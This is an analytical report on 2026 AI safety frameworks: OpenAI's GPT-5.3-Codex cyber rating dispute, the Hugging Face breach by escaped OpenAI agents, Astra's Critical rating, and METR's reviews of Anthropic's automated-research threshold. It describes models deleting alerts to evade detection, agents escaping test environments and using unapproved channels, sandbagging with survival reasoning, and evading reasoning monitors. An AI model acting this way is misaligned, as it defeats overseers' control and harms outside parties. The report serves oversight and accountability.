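The last three rows come from Irregular, a security company that tests frontier models. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older model that OpenAI had not rated High, scored 100%, 80% and 53%, matching or beating GPT-5.3-Codex in all three. The comparison is rough because Irregular used different supporting software for at least one of the older models. GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

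OpenAI acknowledged that its simulated networks are tidier and less well defended than real ones, and that excelling on all three of its tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for High. The rating may well have been one tier too high. But OpenAI had committed to asking whether it could rule High out, and it had little basis for doing so after the model reached every warning score.

### The safeguards OpenAI applied

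OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, such as writing malware or stealing credentials. A fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then rates how dangerous they are. Accounts collect strikes, and people who often use the riskier functions must verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. According to Goldman's *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also held back full API access, which would let developers automate the model, and offered $10 million in credits for work on cyber defence.

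These protections had known weaknesses. On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning monitor caught 77.8% of dangerous prompts and 88.8% of dangerous answers. Between about 60% and 75% of what it flagged was harmless. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, built one in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable mainly because jailbreaks are hard to find and its account monitoring might still catch the people who use them.

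All of this concerns outside users. For models used inside the company, OpenAI had been running a monitoring system for five months, and it covered all internal use of Codex through standard software. The monitoring is asynchronous, so it reviews a model's actions afterwards and cannot block them. OpenAI conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment.

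### What the framework requires

The complaint came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the group argued the High rating had triggered a duty to have misalignment safeguards, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had also broken SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, makes the same case at more length, and points out that OpenAI announced in the card's introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with High, then admitted the shortfall many pages later.

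OpenAI replied in a note in the same system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring these safeguards for every internal deployment of a High cybersecurity model. It wrote that it had intended to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. This includes deceiving people when the attack requires it.

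Four passages in the Preparedness Framework bear on the question:

| Passage | What OpenAI wrote there | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity row, list of safeguards | A High model requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | The duty applies with or without autonomy |
| Cybersecurity row, description of the risk | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass sandboxes or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage all other risks | The duty depends on autonomy |
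| Separate table of abilities under research, row on long-range autonomy | A model at High or Critical in any category requires a misalignment safeguards report | With or without autonomy by its words; possibly only with autonomy by its position |
| Appendix on misaligned models | A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks autonomy, and should support this with autonomy tests | The duty applies with or without autonomy |

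The phrase OpenAI relies on has been in the framework since April 2025, so the company did not invent the condition for this model. The condition makes some sense, because a model that can hack but soon loses track of its plan is less likely to escape control. But the phrase appears in OpenAI's description of the danger. Its list of safeguards has a different condition, the scale of the deployment, and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI's published defence did not rest on the deployment being small.

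The row on long-range autonomy is harder to interpret. It makes no exception for models without autonomy, so on a literal reading the duty would have begun in July 2025, when OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High for biology. But the column is headed "Potential response", and a reader could take the response to apply only once a model has the ability the row describes.

The appendix is the strongest evidence against OpenAI's reading. It lists five claims that could show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm, and lack of autonomy is one of them. If lack of autonomy removed the duty, OpenAI would not need to offer it as a way of fulfilling the duty. The appendix is only illustrative, but together with the list of safeguards it makes the unconditional reading more natural. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* seems to have read the document the same way in 2025, when no decision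 yet depended on which reading was right. It praised version 2 for prominently including misalignment risks during internal deployment.

The description of the risk gives OpenAI's reading some support, so the wording is slightly more ambiguous than some other readers concluded in 2026. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion.

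The two readings differ less in practice than they appear to. Even under the unconditional reading, OpenAI could have released GPT-5.3-Codex by arguing in a misalignment safeguards report that the model's lack of autonomy limited the risk. It would have had to present its evidence, state the limits of that evidence and persuade the Safety Advisory Group that the remaining risk was small enough. The appendix lists asynchronous monitoring as one measure that could support such a case, along with stronger measures such as human approval of a model's actions.

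### How OpenAI judged autonomy

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", and that this conclusion was based on proxy evaluations and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. In the system card, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy or to set a threshold for it. One of these proxies was TerminalBench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Such tasks differ greatly from an undirected cyberattack, in which a model may also have to deceive people.

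Other results in the card give OpenAI's position some support. GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, so it seems unlikely to manage a complex attack alone. Irregular's testers also had to restart it when it stopped working on a challenge, often because it had asked for hints or given up, contrary to its instructions.

But there was also evidence of growing autonomy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes). OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project said that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. GPT-5.3-Codex probably fell short of OpenAI's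 demanding definition, but the company had no test that could establish this with much confidence.

The model had also shown some of the skill that makes autonomy dangerous. In a Cyber Range scenario about evading detection, it at first set off too many alarms to complete the task. It then found a key in a log, used it to enter the system that stored the alerts, deleted them and completed the task. After OpenAI's testers closed this route, the model tried similar ones without success. The episode shows that the model could defeat a monitoring system, which is the ability that worried OpenAI in its description of the risk. It is not evidence that the model would do so unprompted, because evading the defences was the assignment.

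Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage other AI models in a simple simulated setting. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and outperformed human machine-learning practitioners. Apollo warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's argument, which relies on the model's lack of autonomy, is one of these.

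### Reading a condition narrowly and lowering a rating

OpenAI treated two similar uncertainties about GPT-5.3-Codex in opposite ways. It could not tell whether the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed the model did and switched on the misuse safeguards. It could not measure long-range autonomy well either, but it assumed the model lacked that ability and did not require the misalignment safeguards. If OpenAI had applied the same precautionary standard to autonomy, it would have had to ask whether it could rule that ability out.

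The C / (C + L) rule also applies to a pair of conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 50% chance of having High cyber capability and, if it does, a 10% chance of also having long-range autonomy. The chance that it has both is 5%. With the earlier figures of $50 million for C and $5 billion for L, the cut-off is just under 1%, so the developer should apply the safeguards.

A model that rarely misbehaves is less dangerous, even if it is autonomous. OpenAI made part of this better argument when it wrote that its internal monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment. If this low propensity reduced the expected loss to $500 million, the cut-off would rise to about 9% and the safeguards would no longer be worth their cost. Apollo's findings of low rates of covert deception partly support OpenAI. But Apollo also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed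 on questions about its capabilities, and in some cases had reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. The Safety Advisory Group could have weighed this evidence in a misalignment safeguards report.

The narrow reading of the condition left the model at High, and outside users still met the filters, identity checks and account monitoring. If OpenAI had lowered the rating, it would have had to explain why a model that passed every warning score did not belong at High. For the misalignment safeguards, however, the narrow reading had the same effect as a lower tier.

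A narrow reading is also harder to notice. A rating appears in the first lines of a system card, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this one publicly. But the condition that kept the misalignment safeguards from applying had no threshold, no tier of its own and no robust test, and OpenAI explained it in a note near the end of the card. Someone who knew only that the model was rated High could reasonably have assumed that every safeguard in the High row was in place.

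OpenAI could have avoided much of the suspicion by clarifying its framework earlier. In November 2025, it wrote in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". An amendment to the framework requires only a review by the Safety Advisory Group and a decision by OpenAI's leadership, and the company had roughly three months to make one. The Midas Project likewise argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Instead, OpenAI published its interpretation only when it had a model to release that benefited from it. This timing does not prove bad faith, since the company may not have noticed the problem until it had to apply the rule.

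### What came of the complaint

No authority seems to have ruled on the Midas Project's accusation. In February 2026, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. A month after launching GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI extended that model's cyber safety approach to a general-purpose model, as described in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

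In September 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported further allegations by the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of at least three violations that year. The allegations concerned OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI had promised under the framework to give each new model a risk tier for dangers including loss of control, but had not published any of these tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied.

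On 16 November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, but over a different event, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, traces the suit to an investigation of the attack that Bonta's office had announced two months earlier. The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The suit overlaps with the February dispute in alleging that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

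OpenAI promised in February to clarify its intended meaning in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. Version 2 still appears to be in force, so the autonomy condition remains in a system card for a model that OpenAI has since replaced. The condition would no longer exempt OpenAI's newest models anyway. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) reported that the models behind the July attack had operated independently for days, which would seem to count as long-range autonomy. Even on OpenAI's own reading, large-scale internal use of those models would require misalignment safeguards.

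## The OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face and the later Critical rating

In July 2026, two OpenAI models undergoing internal security tests got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several AI safety experts concluded that the models had reached Critical, the tier at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI never gave either model that rating. About seven weeks later, it gave the rating to a different model, Astra, which it released two days after that.

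### The ratings in July

One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest release. In its system card for the GPT-5.6 models, dated 9 July, OpenAI treated Sol as High for cybersecurity and below Critical. The agents (copies of a model working through tasks on their own) had reached the internet on 8 July.

OpenAI had tried to rule out a Critical rating by having Sol search for unknown flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, for days at a time. Sol found credible weaknesses and got partway to exploiting some of them, but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI attributed this mainly to Sol's poor judgment about which leads to pursue, and counted the result as evidence against a Critical rating.

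The only test that OpenAI listed under the Critical threshold covered just half of the Critical definition. It mostly tested whether a model could find and exploit unknown flaws, and much less whether it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack.

The second model caused most of the damage, and its rating is harder to establish. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described the model as a research model for internal use only, comparable in scale to Sol. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI said it had trained the model for persistence and for working with other agents, and that only a few of its staff used it.

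OpenAI does not appear to have published a rating for this research model. On 7 August it wrote that it had assessed its previous models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", as High. That could include research prototypes or only released models. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, so the research model was either rated High or not rated.

The Preparedness Framework may not have required a rating. OpenAI applies it to every frontier model it plans to release, and to agentic systems that substantially extend the capability frontier, even if it deploys them only internally. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI could argue that a prototype with a handful of users was not "deployed". But when OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it described the prototype as "even more capable" than Sol. Such a model seems to fall within the framework's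 scope, and the group should at least have considered it before the hardest hacking tests began.

### The Critical definition against the incident

The table below shows a phrase-by-phrase check of OpenAI's definition. The first four rows cover one condition and the last three cover the other. A model meets the definition if it meets either condition.

| Wording of the definition | What happened in July | Does it fit? |
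|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" (working attacks on flaws the software's makers don't know about) | Agents found and used several, in Hugging Face's platform and in a product that OpenAI ran internally | Yes |
| "of all severity levels" | Agents gained deep control of some machines, but not clearly through new flaws of the most severe kind | Unclear |
| "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Agents broke into systems at two companies and a customer's application at a third | Probably not "many" |
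| "without human intervention" | OpenAI wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed" | Yes |
| "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" | Agents planned and carried out an intrusion over several days and divided up the work | Very likely |
| "against hardened targets" | The targets were a company's live systems and a test environment OpenAI had checked, but passwords that users had left exposed made the attack easier | Probably |
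| "given only a high level desired goal" | OpenAI had set the agents hacking exercises, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face | Yes |

In July, three experts made the case to Nolan for a Critical rating. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it "looks awfully like" the research model had met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, thought that "a plain reading" would put the models over the threshold, since they had worked alone for a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold works.

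Johnson also gave the best reason for doubt based on the definition's wording. The definition mentions exploits "of all severity levels", and he wasn't sure that the ones used against Hugging Face qualified. OpenAI might require more serious exploits, such as ones that take over the kernel, the core of a computer's operating system. The technical report doesn't resolve this doubt. Agents exploited a kernel flaw on OpenAI's own machines on 19 July, but that flaw was already public.

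However, Johnson's doubt applies only to the first condition, and the second does not refer to severity or to "many" systems. OpenAI's notes on the threshold help clarify "novel" by giving attacks that use new zero-days as an example. The main uncertainty is whether Hugging Face counts as "hardened", which the framework does not define. Thousands of agents pooled their work, and OpenAI believes this took them well beyond what any one of them could have done. But it would be odd to read the threshold as excusing a model because its copies cooperated, since an attacker could also run many copies.

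The research model therefore probably met the second condition, but the evidence on the first is incomplete. Sol's smaller role fits a High rating, because its agents mostly reused access and methods that the research model's agents had found.

OpenAI never answered Calvin's question directly. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the company was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report. On 28 July OpenAI added that it would take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee under the Preparedness Framework. The technical report, published on 26 August, has sections on the research model's role and training but none on its tier. When OpenAI updated Sol that month, its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* again treated the model as High. OpenAI does not seem to have explained which part of the Critical definition the research model failed to meet.

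### What depended on the rating

The safeguards that come with a High rating mainly cover a model's release and large-scale internal use. An internal prototype test is not a release and may not count as large-scale use, so most of these safeguards might not have applied to the test in which the research model escaped, even if OpenAI had rated the model High.

A Critical rating would have covered the test, because its duties apply during development.

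By late July the rating made little difference to the research model itself, because OpenAI had stopped all training and use of it by 25 July and locked away its weights. Those steps are stricter than the halt that a Critical rating requires. The rating still mattered for other models. If a model of about Sol's size had reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI would have had reason to reassess every model of similar capability, and outsiders would have learned where the company thought the threshold was.

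An earlier rating could have prevented the incident, and OpenAI had evidence to prompt one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the signs that, according to the technical report, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unapproved channel, and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about one of the hacking tests, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. The responders closed the security holes they knew of, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

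OpenAI's staff treated these events as security faults, but they were also evidence of what the models could do. They were arguably better evidence than a benchmark score, because the agents were defeating real defences, not ones built for a test. The framework lets the Safety Advisory Group weigh all available evidence, but OpenAI has not said whether any of this evidence reached the group before the breach.

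In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. But version 2 was still in force when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, and the company had spent August working out Critical-level protections for a model that already existed.

### Testing a model before it has a rating

A developer has to test a model before rating it, so the riskiest test may take place under the protections of a lower tier, or of no tier. The problem is worst in cybersecurity. OpenAI tests the limits of a model's abilities by switching off the filters that would normally block hacking, giving the model a lot of computing power and telling it to attack a target. A model that is Critical takes this test before anyone knows it needs Critical safeguards.

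Some of this risk is unavoidable, because a model that refuses to hack will score badly on a hacking test. Other protections interfere with the measurement much less. Staff can isolate the model, have a second system read its reasoning, and keep someone on hand to stop the run. The model might hold back if it detected the monitoring, but that seems tolerable.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning. It ran them on many of its largest training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

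A simple remedy would be to test every model under the protections of the tier above the one the developer expects it to get. The C / (C + L) rule strongly supports this because the extra safeguards are needed only during the test. Suppose, hypothetically, that the safeguards add $1 million to the cost of a round of tests and that an escape from an under-protected test would cause an expected loss of $500 million. The cut-off is then about 0.2%, so the developer should use the stronger protections if it sees at least a 1 in 500 chance that the model belongs in the higher tier.

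OpenAI has since moved in this direction by requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Staff can apply this rule to a model that has no tier yet, because they only have to compare it with one they know. They may still misjudge a model's capability during training, but the rule would have covered the research model.

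Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. Monitoring and isolation may not be enough to contain AI agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent more escapes. Axios also reported in August that Anthropic had found evidence that its models breached real systems during evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

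### Astra and the pauses

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from early tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it said so publicly the next day. This amounted to a precautionary Critical rating. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI safety researcher Boaz Barak said he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

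People often speak of a single pause, but OpenAI stopped several kinds of work at different times:

| Work | When OpenAI stopped it | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Case by case, with a limited way to run code restored fairly quickly |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's training | After the incident | After two weeks |
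| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | 28 August |
| Astra work below the new security standard | 7 August | As each piece met the standard; many were still waiting on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Date not published | Still on hold on 1 September |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* judged the pause "narrower than the word implies". Both descriptions seem fair, because OpenAI accepted real delays but some Astra training continued under the stricter controls.

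This makes it hard to say whether OpenAI carried out the halt that its framework requires. The duty to halt formally begins when a model reaches Critical. By the time OpenAI made that finding, on 1 September, it had also concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, so the formal halt lasted no time. The delays to Astra had begun earlier, some in response to the Hugging Face incident and others after 6 August, when OpenAI only suspected that the model was Critical. Acting on suspicion is more cautious than waiting for proof, but a strict reader could object that "halt further development" should have stopped all of Astra's training until OpenAI had finished defining the new standard.

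### The evidence for Critical

Astra did much better than Sol on almost every cyber test, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 1 of 22 targets | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how programs function without their source code, in up to four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 challenges | 86 of 226 |
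| Irregular: long, multi-stage attacks | 6 of 10 scenarios | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI gave that score less weight because some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. It then built a version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than Sol and also found two previously unreported flaws.

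The most convincing evidence came from tests that OpenAI's experts supervised. They gave Astra a goal, ordinary research tools and up to 64 assisting agents, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer its work. Astra broke through a widely used browser's defences in 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours by exploiting a new flaw in the kernel.

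The kernel result is the kind of evidence Johnson had thought the "all severity levels" clause might require. The evidence for "many hardened" systems is weaker. OpenAI's experts tested a browser and an operating system. Irregular, the outside security company, saw successful attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none on fully hardened targets. Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

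OpenAI therefore rated Astra Critical without showing that it met every word of the definition. This was sensible, since a model that can defeat a current browser and an operating system in a couple of days can probably defeat other targets. But a similarly practical reading of the definition would also have put the July research model close to the Critical threshold, and possibly over it. Its agents had attacked a company that was defending itself, whereas Astra had its targets' source code and faced no defenders.

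### The added safeguards

OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved versions, restricted who could use them, and isolated the systems that ran them. Each new version had to pass behavioural tests before staff could use it, and its use was limited at first. A monitoring system checked Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools, and alerted people who could stop the activity. If they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

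For outside users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added the misalignment monitor to the public product, where it can stop a task automatically. At first, OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI also built a test based on the July incident. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking exercises and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later revised the system card to warn that a model with no failures in a test may still be unreliable elsewhere, partly because models may recognise when they are being tested.

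OpenAI has strengthened its monitoring, but its models have also become harder to monitor. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

### Did the tiers work?

On a favourable reading, the framework worked as intended. OpenAI had written down in advance what would count as Critical, tested Astra before release and announced its doubts within a day. It then delayed the model and strengthened its protections at considerable cost. OpenAI has repeatedly said that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. It told reporters that its new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were.

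The less favourable reading is that the tiers worked only because an incident had already forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI says the two-week training pause followed the incident and was meant to harden its research systems. A source told Axios that the incident had set off a broader change in how AI companies think about scaling up safely. Another warning was a separate escape by a different unreleased model, which OpenAI described the day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

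Astra was also more closely connected to these events than OpenAI's statement might suggest. On 19 July, agents running another internal model in Astra's family regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's services. OpenAI points out that this model had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. It took no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so the statement about Astra is accurate. But OpenAI had seen a closely related model get past its internal security less than three weeks before it announced its doubts about Astra.

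The favourable reading fits the rating fairly well, because Astra's test results were strong enough that OpenAI would probably have had to consider Critical even if nothing had happened in July. The other reading fits the safeguards better. OpenAI had started rebuilding its research security weeks before it had doubts about Astra, and without that earlier work it is hard to see how it could have gone from "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days. The tiers also did nothing to stop the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release.

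OpenAI believes the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the incident. In later tests, models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That reduction might not be enough on its own for a test with thousands of agents. In a hypothetical case where 1 agent in 20 would otherwise try something dangerous, a hundredfold reduction would leave 1 in 2,000, or two or three in a test with 5,000 agents, and OpenAI's other safeguards would have to catch them.

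Even if OpenAI is right, its claim is more reassuring about customers' use of its models than about the next round of tests. Some production safeguards are meant to block hacking, so OpenAI cannot leave them all on while measuring how well a model hacks.

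## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and METR's reviews of it

Outsiders who doubted OpenAI's ratings in 2026 had to rely on what the company published. Anthropic allowed a closer check of its rating for automated AI research. METR reviewed two of Anthropic's Risk Reports that year using unpublished material, and spent eleven weeks estimating the company's pace of progress from internal data.

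Anthropic worries about automated research because it could cause many other dangers at once. Rapid progress could upset the balance of power within and between countries, and models with dangerous goals could exploit the technology they had helped develop. If the research is about AI itself, better models would also help build even better ones. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that the value at stake could be a multiple of that in its other threat models, though its staff disagreed about how likely the harm was.

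### What the threshold measures

Anthropic changed its description of the threshold during 2026. In February its staff still asked whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, a question tied to the older system of AI Safety Levels. That month's rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 3, came with industry-wide recommendations describing AI that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. By August the policy specified the acceleration as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". The phrase appears in *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong overview of the August report. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but fine.

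A threshold set at a doubling of the pace of AI progress is easier to check than one that depends on the word "dramatically". Anthropic should also reach a doubling long before it fully automates its research. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is far higher than a doubling.

But testing a model can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the threshold describes the pace of the whole company's research, which also depends on its staff, computers and luck. The phrase "pre-AI-assisted rates" is also ambiguous. It could mean the pace of some earlier year, or the pace Anthropic would manage today without AI tools. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) described the August finding in the second sense, as a comparison with work done without AI.

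Crossing the threshold does not appear to oblige Anthropic to stop anything, because it has dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. In February it wrote that its Risk Reports would have to become more comprehensive if it grew less confident that its model was below the threshold. It also hoped to strengthen its security against well-resourced attackers, and its methods for finding dangerous goals, as models approached the threshold. METR calls the doubling an "early warning threshold", which fits because a company can cross it while the risk of catastrophe is still low.

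### February: "very low", on the word of 16 employees

The February report covered Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, and rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". Anthropic argued that the model was far from being able to automate all of the company's AI research, and gave five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering | Solved about 21 of 45 on average |
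| Internal tasks in improving machine-learning code and training small models | At or near the top score on most tasks |
| Internal tasks modelled on the work of Anthropic's researchers | 0.613, when a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the level of an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | By Anthropic's count, nobody thought the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months |
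| Trend in the performance of successive models | Fairly steady progress over about a year, with low confidence |

The model's score of 0.613 was too high for the test to rule out dangerous capability. In May 2025, Anthropic had moved Claude Opus 4 up a tier after a similar failure to rule out danger in biology. This time it relied on other evidence, mainly the survey, and kept the model's rating.

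The staff explained their answers by saying that the model could not manage a week of ambiguous work by itself, lacked taste, and struggled to revise its plans in response to new information. Their estimates of how much it raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. The median was 100%, a doubling, although the same report found no acceleration in the company's progress.

### What METR found wrong with the survey

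METR began its review on 6 March 2026 and finished in May. Anthropic gave METR an unpublished supplement with the survey's questions, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for acceleration. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

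The lowest probability staff could choose for the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, which is far from "very low", they would all have ticked that box and Anthropic would have reported the same unanimous result. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write any percentage.

The survey's wording also made reassuring answers more likely. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed the next safety level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 initially gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic contacted those five, but apparently not the others, to clarify their answers. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, though it had only summaries of them. One of the five never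 directly answered the question. According to the summary of its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one, and expected the company to correct the text.

METR's other main objection was to Anthropic's argument that a model which can't fully automate research poses little risk of this kind. METR pointed out that AI could run all the experiments, write all the code and analyse all the results while people still chose the direction, and that this could speed up progress enormously. A survey about replacing an employee would not detect that speed-up. The objection is strong, and a threshold based on the pace of progress addresses it better than one based on replacing a researcher.

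METR accepted the "very low" rating because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests had found limits to Opus 4.6's abilities, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a scientific field. This evidence reasonably supports a rating made in May, but Anthropic had no such record of public use when it released the model in February. A developer will never have one for a model it keeps internal.

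### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. Benzinga reported that by then Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production software. Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It still judged the risk low, but with less confidence than in February because its best tests had saturated.

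The report also disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described it as more capable than Mythos 5, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic meant to keep it for internal use. Its lead depends on the measure. On Anthropic's general index of capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equated to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspected that the company had built Model 2 for internal work and neglected its general skills. If so, the general index understates the model's ability to help with research, which is the ability relevant to this threshold.

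### Measuring a speed-up with no control group

Properly measuring the effect of AI on Anthropic's research would require a second Anthropic with the same people and computers but no AI tools. No such company exists, so researchers use substitutes, each with its own bias.

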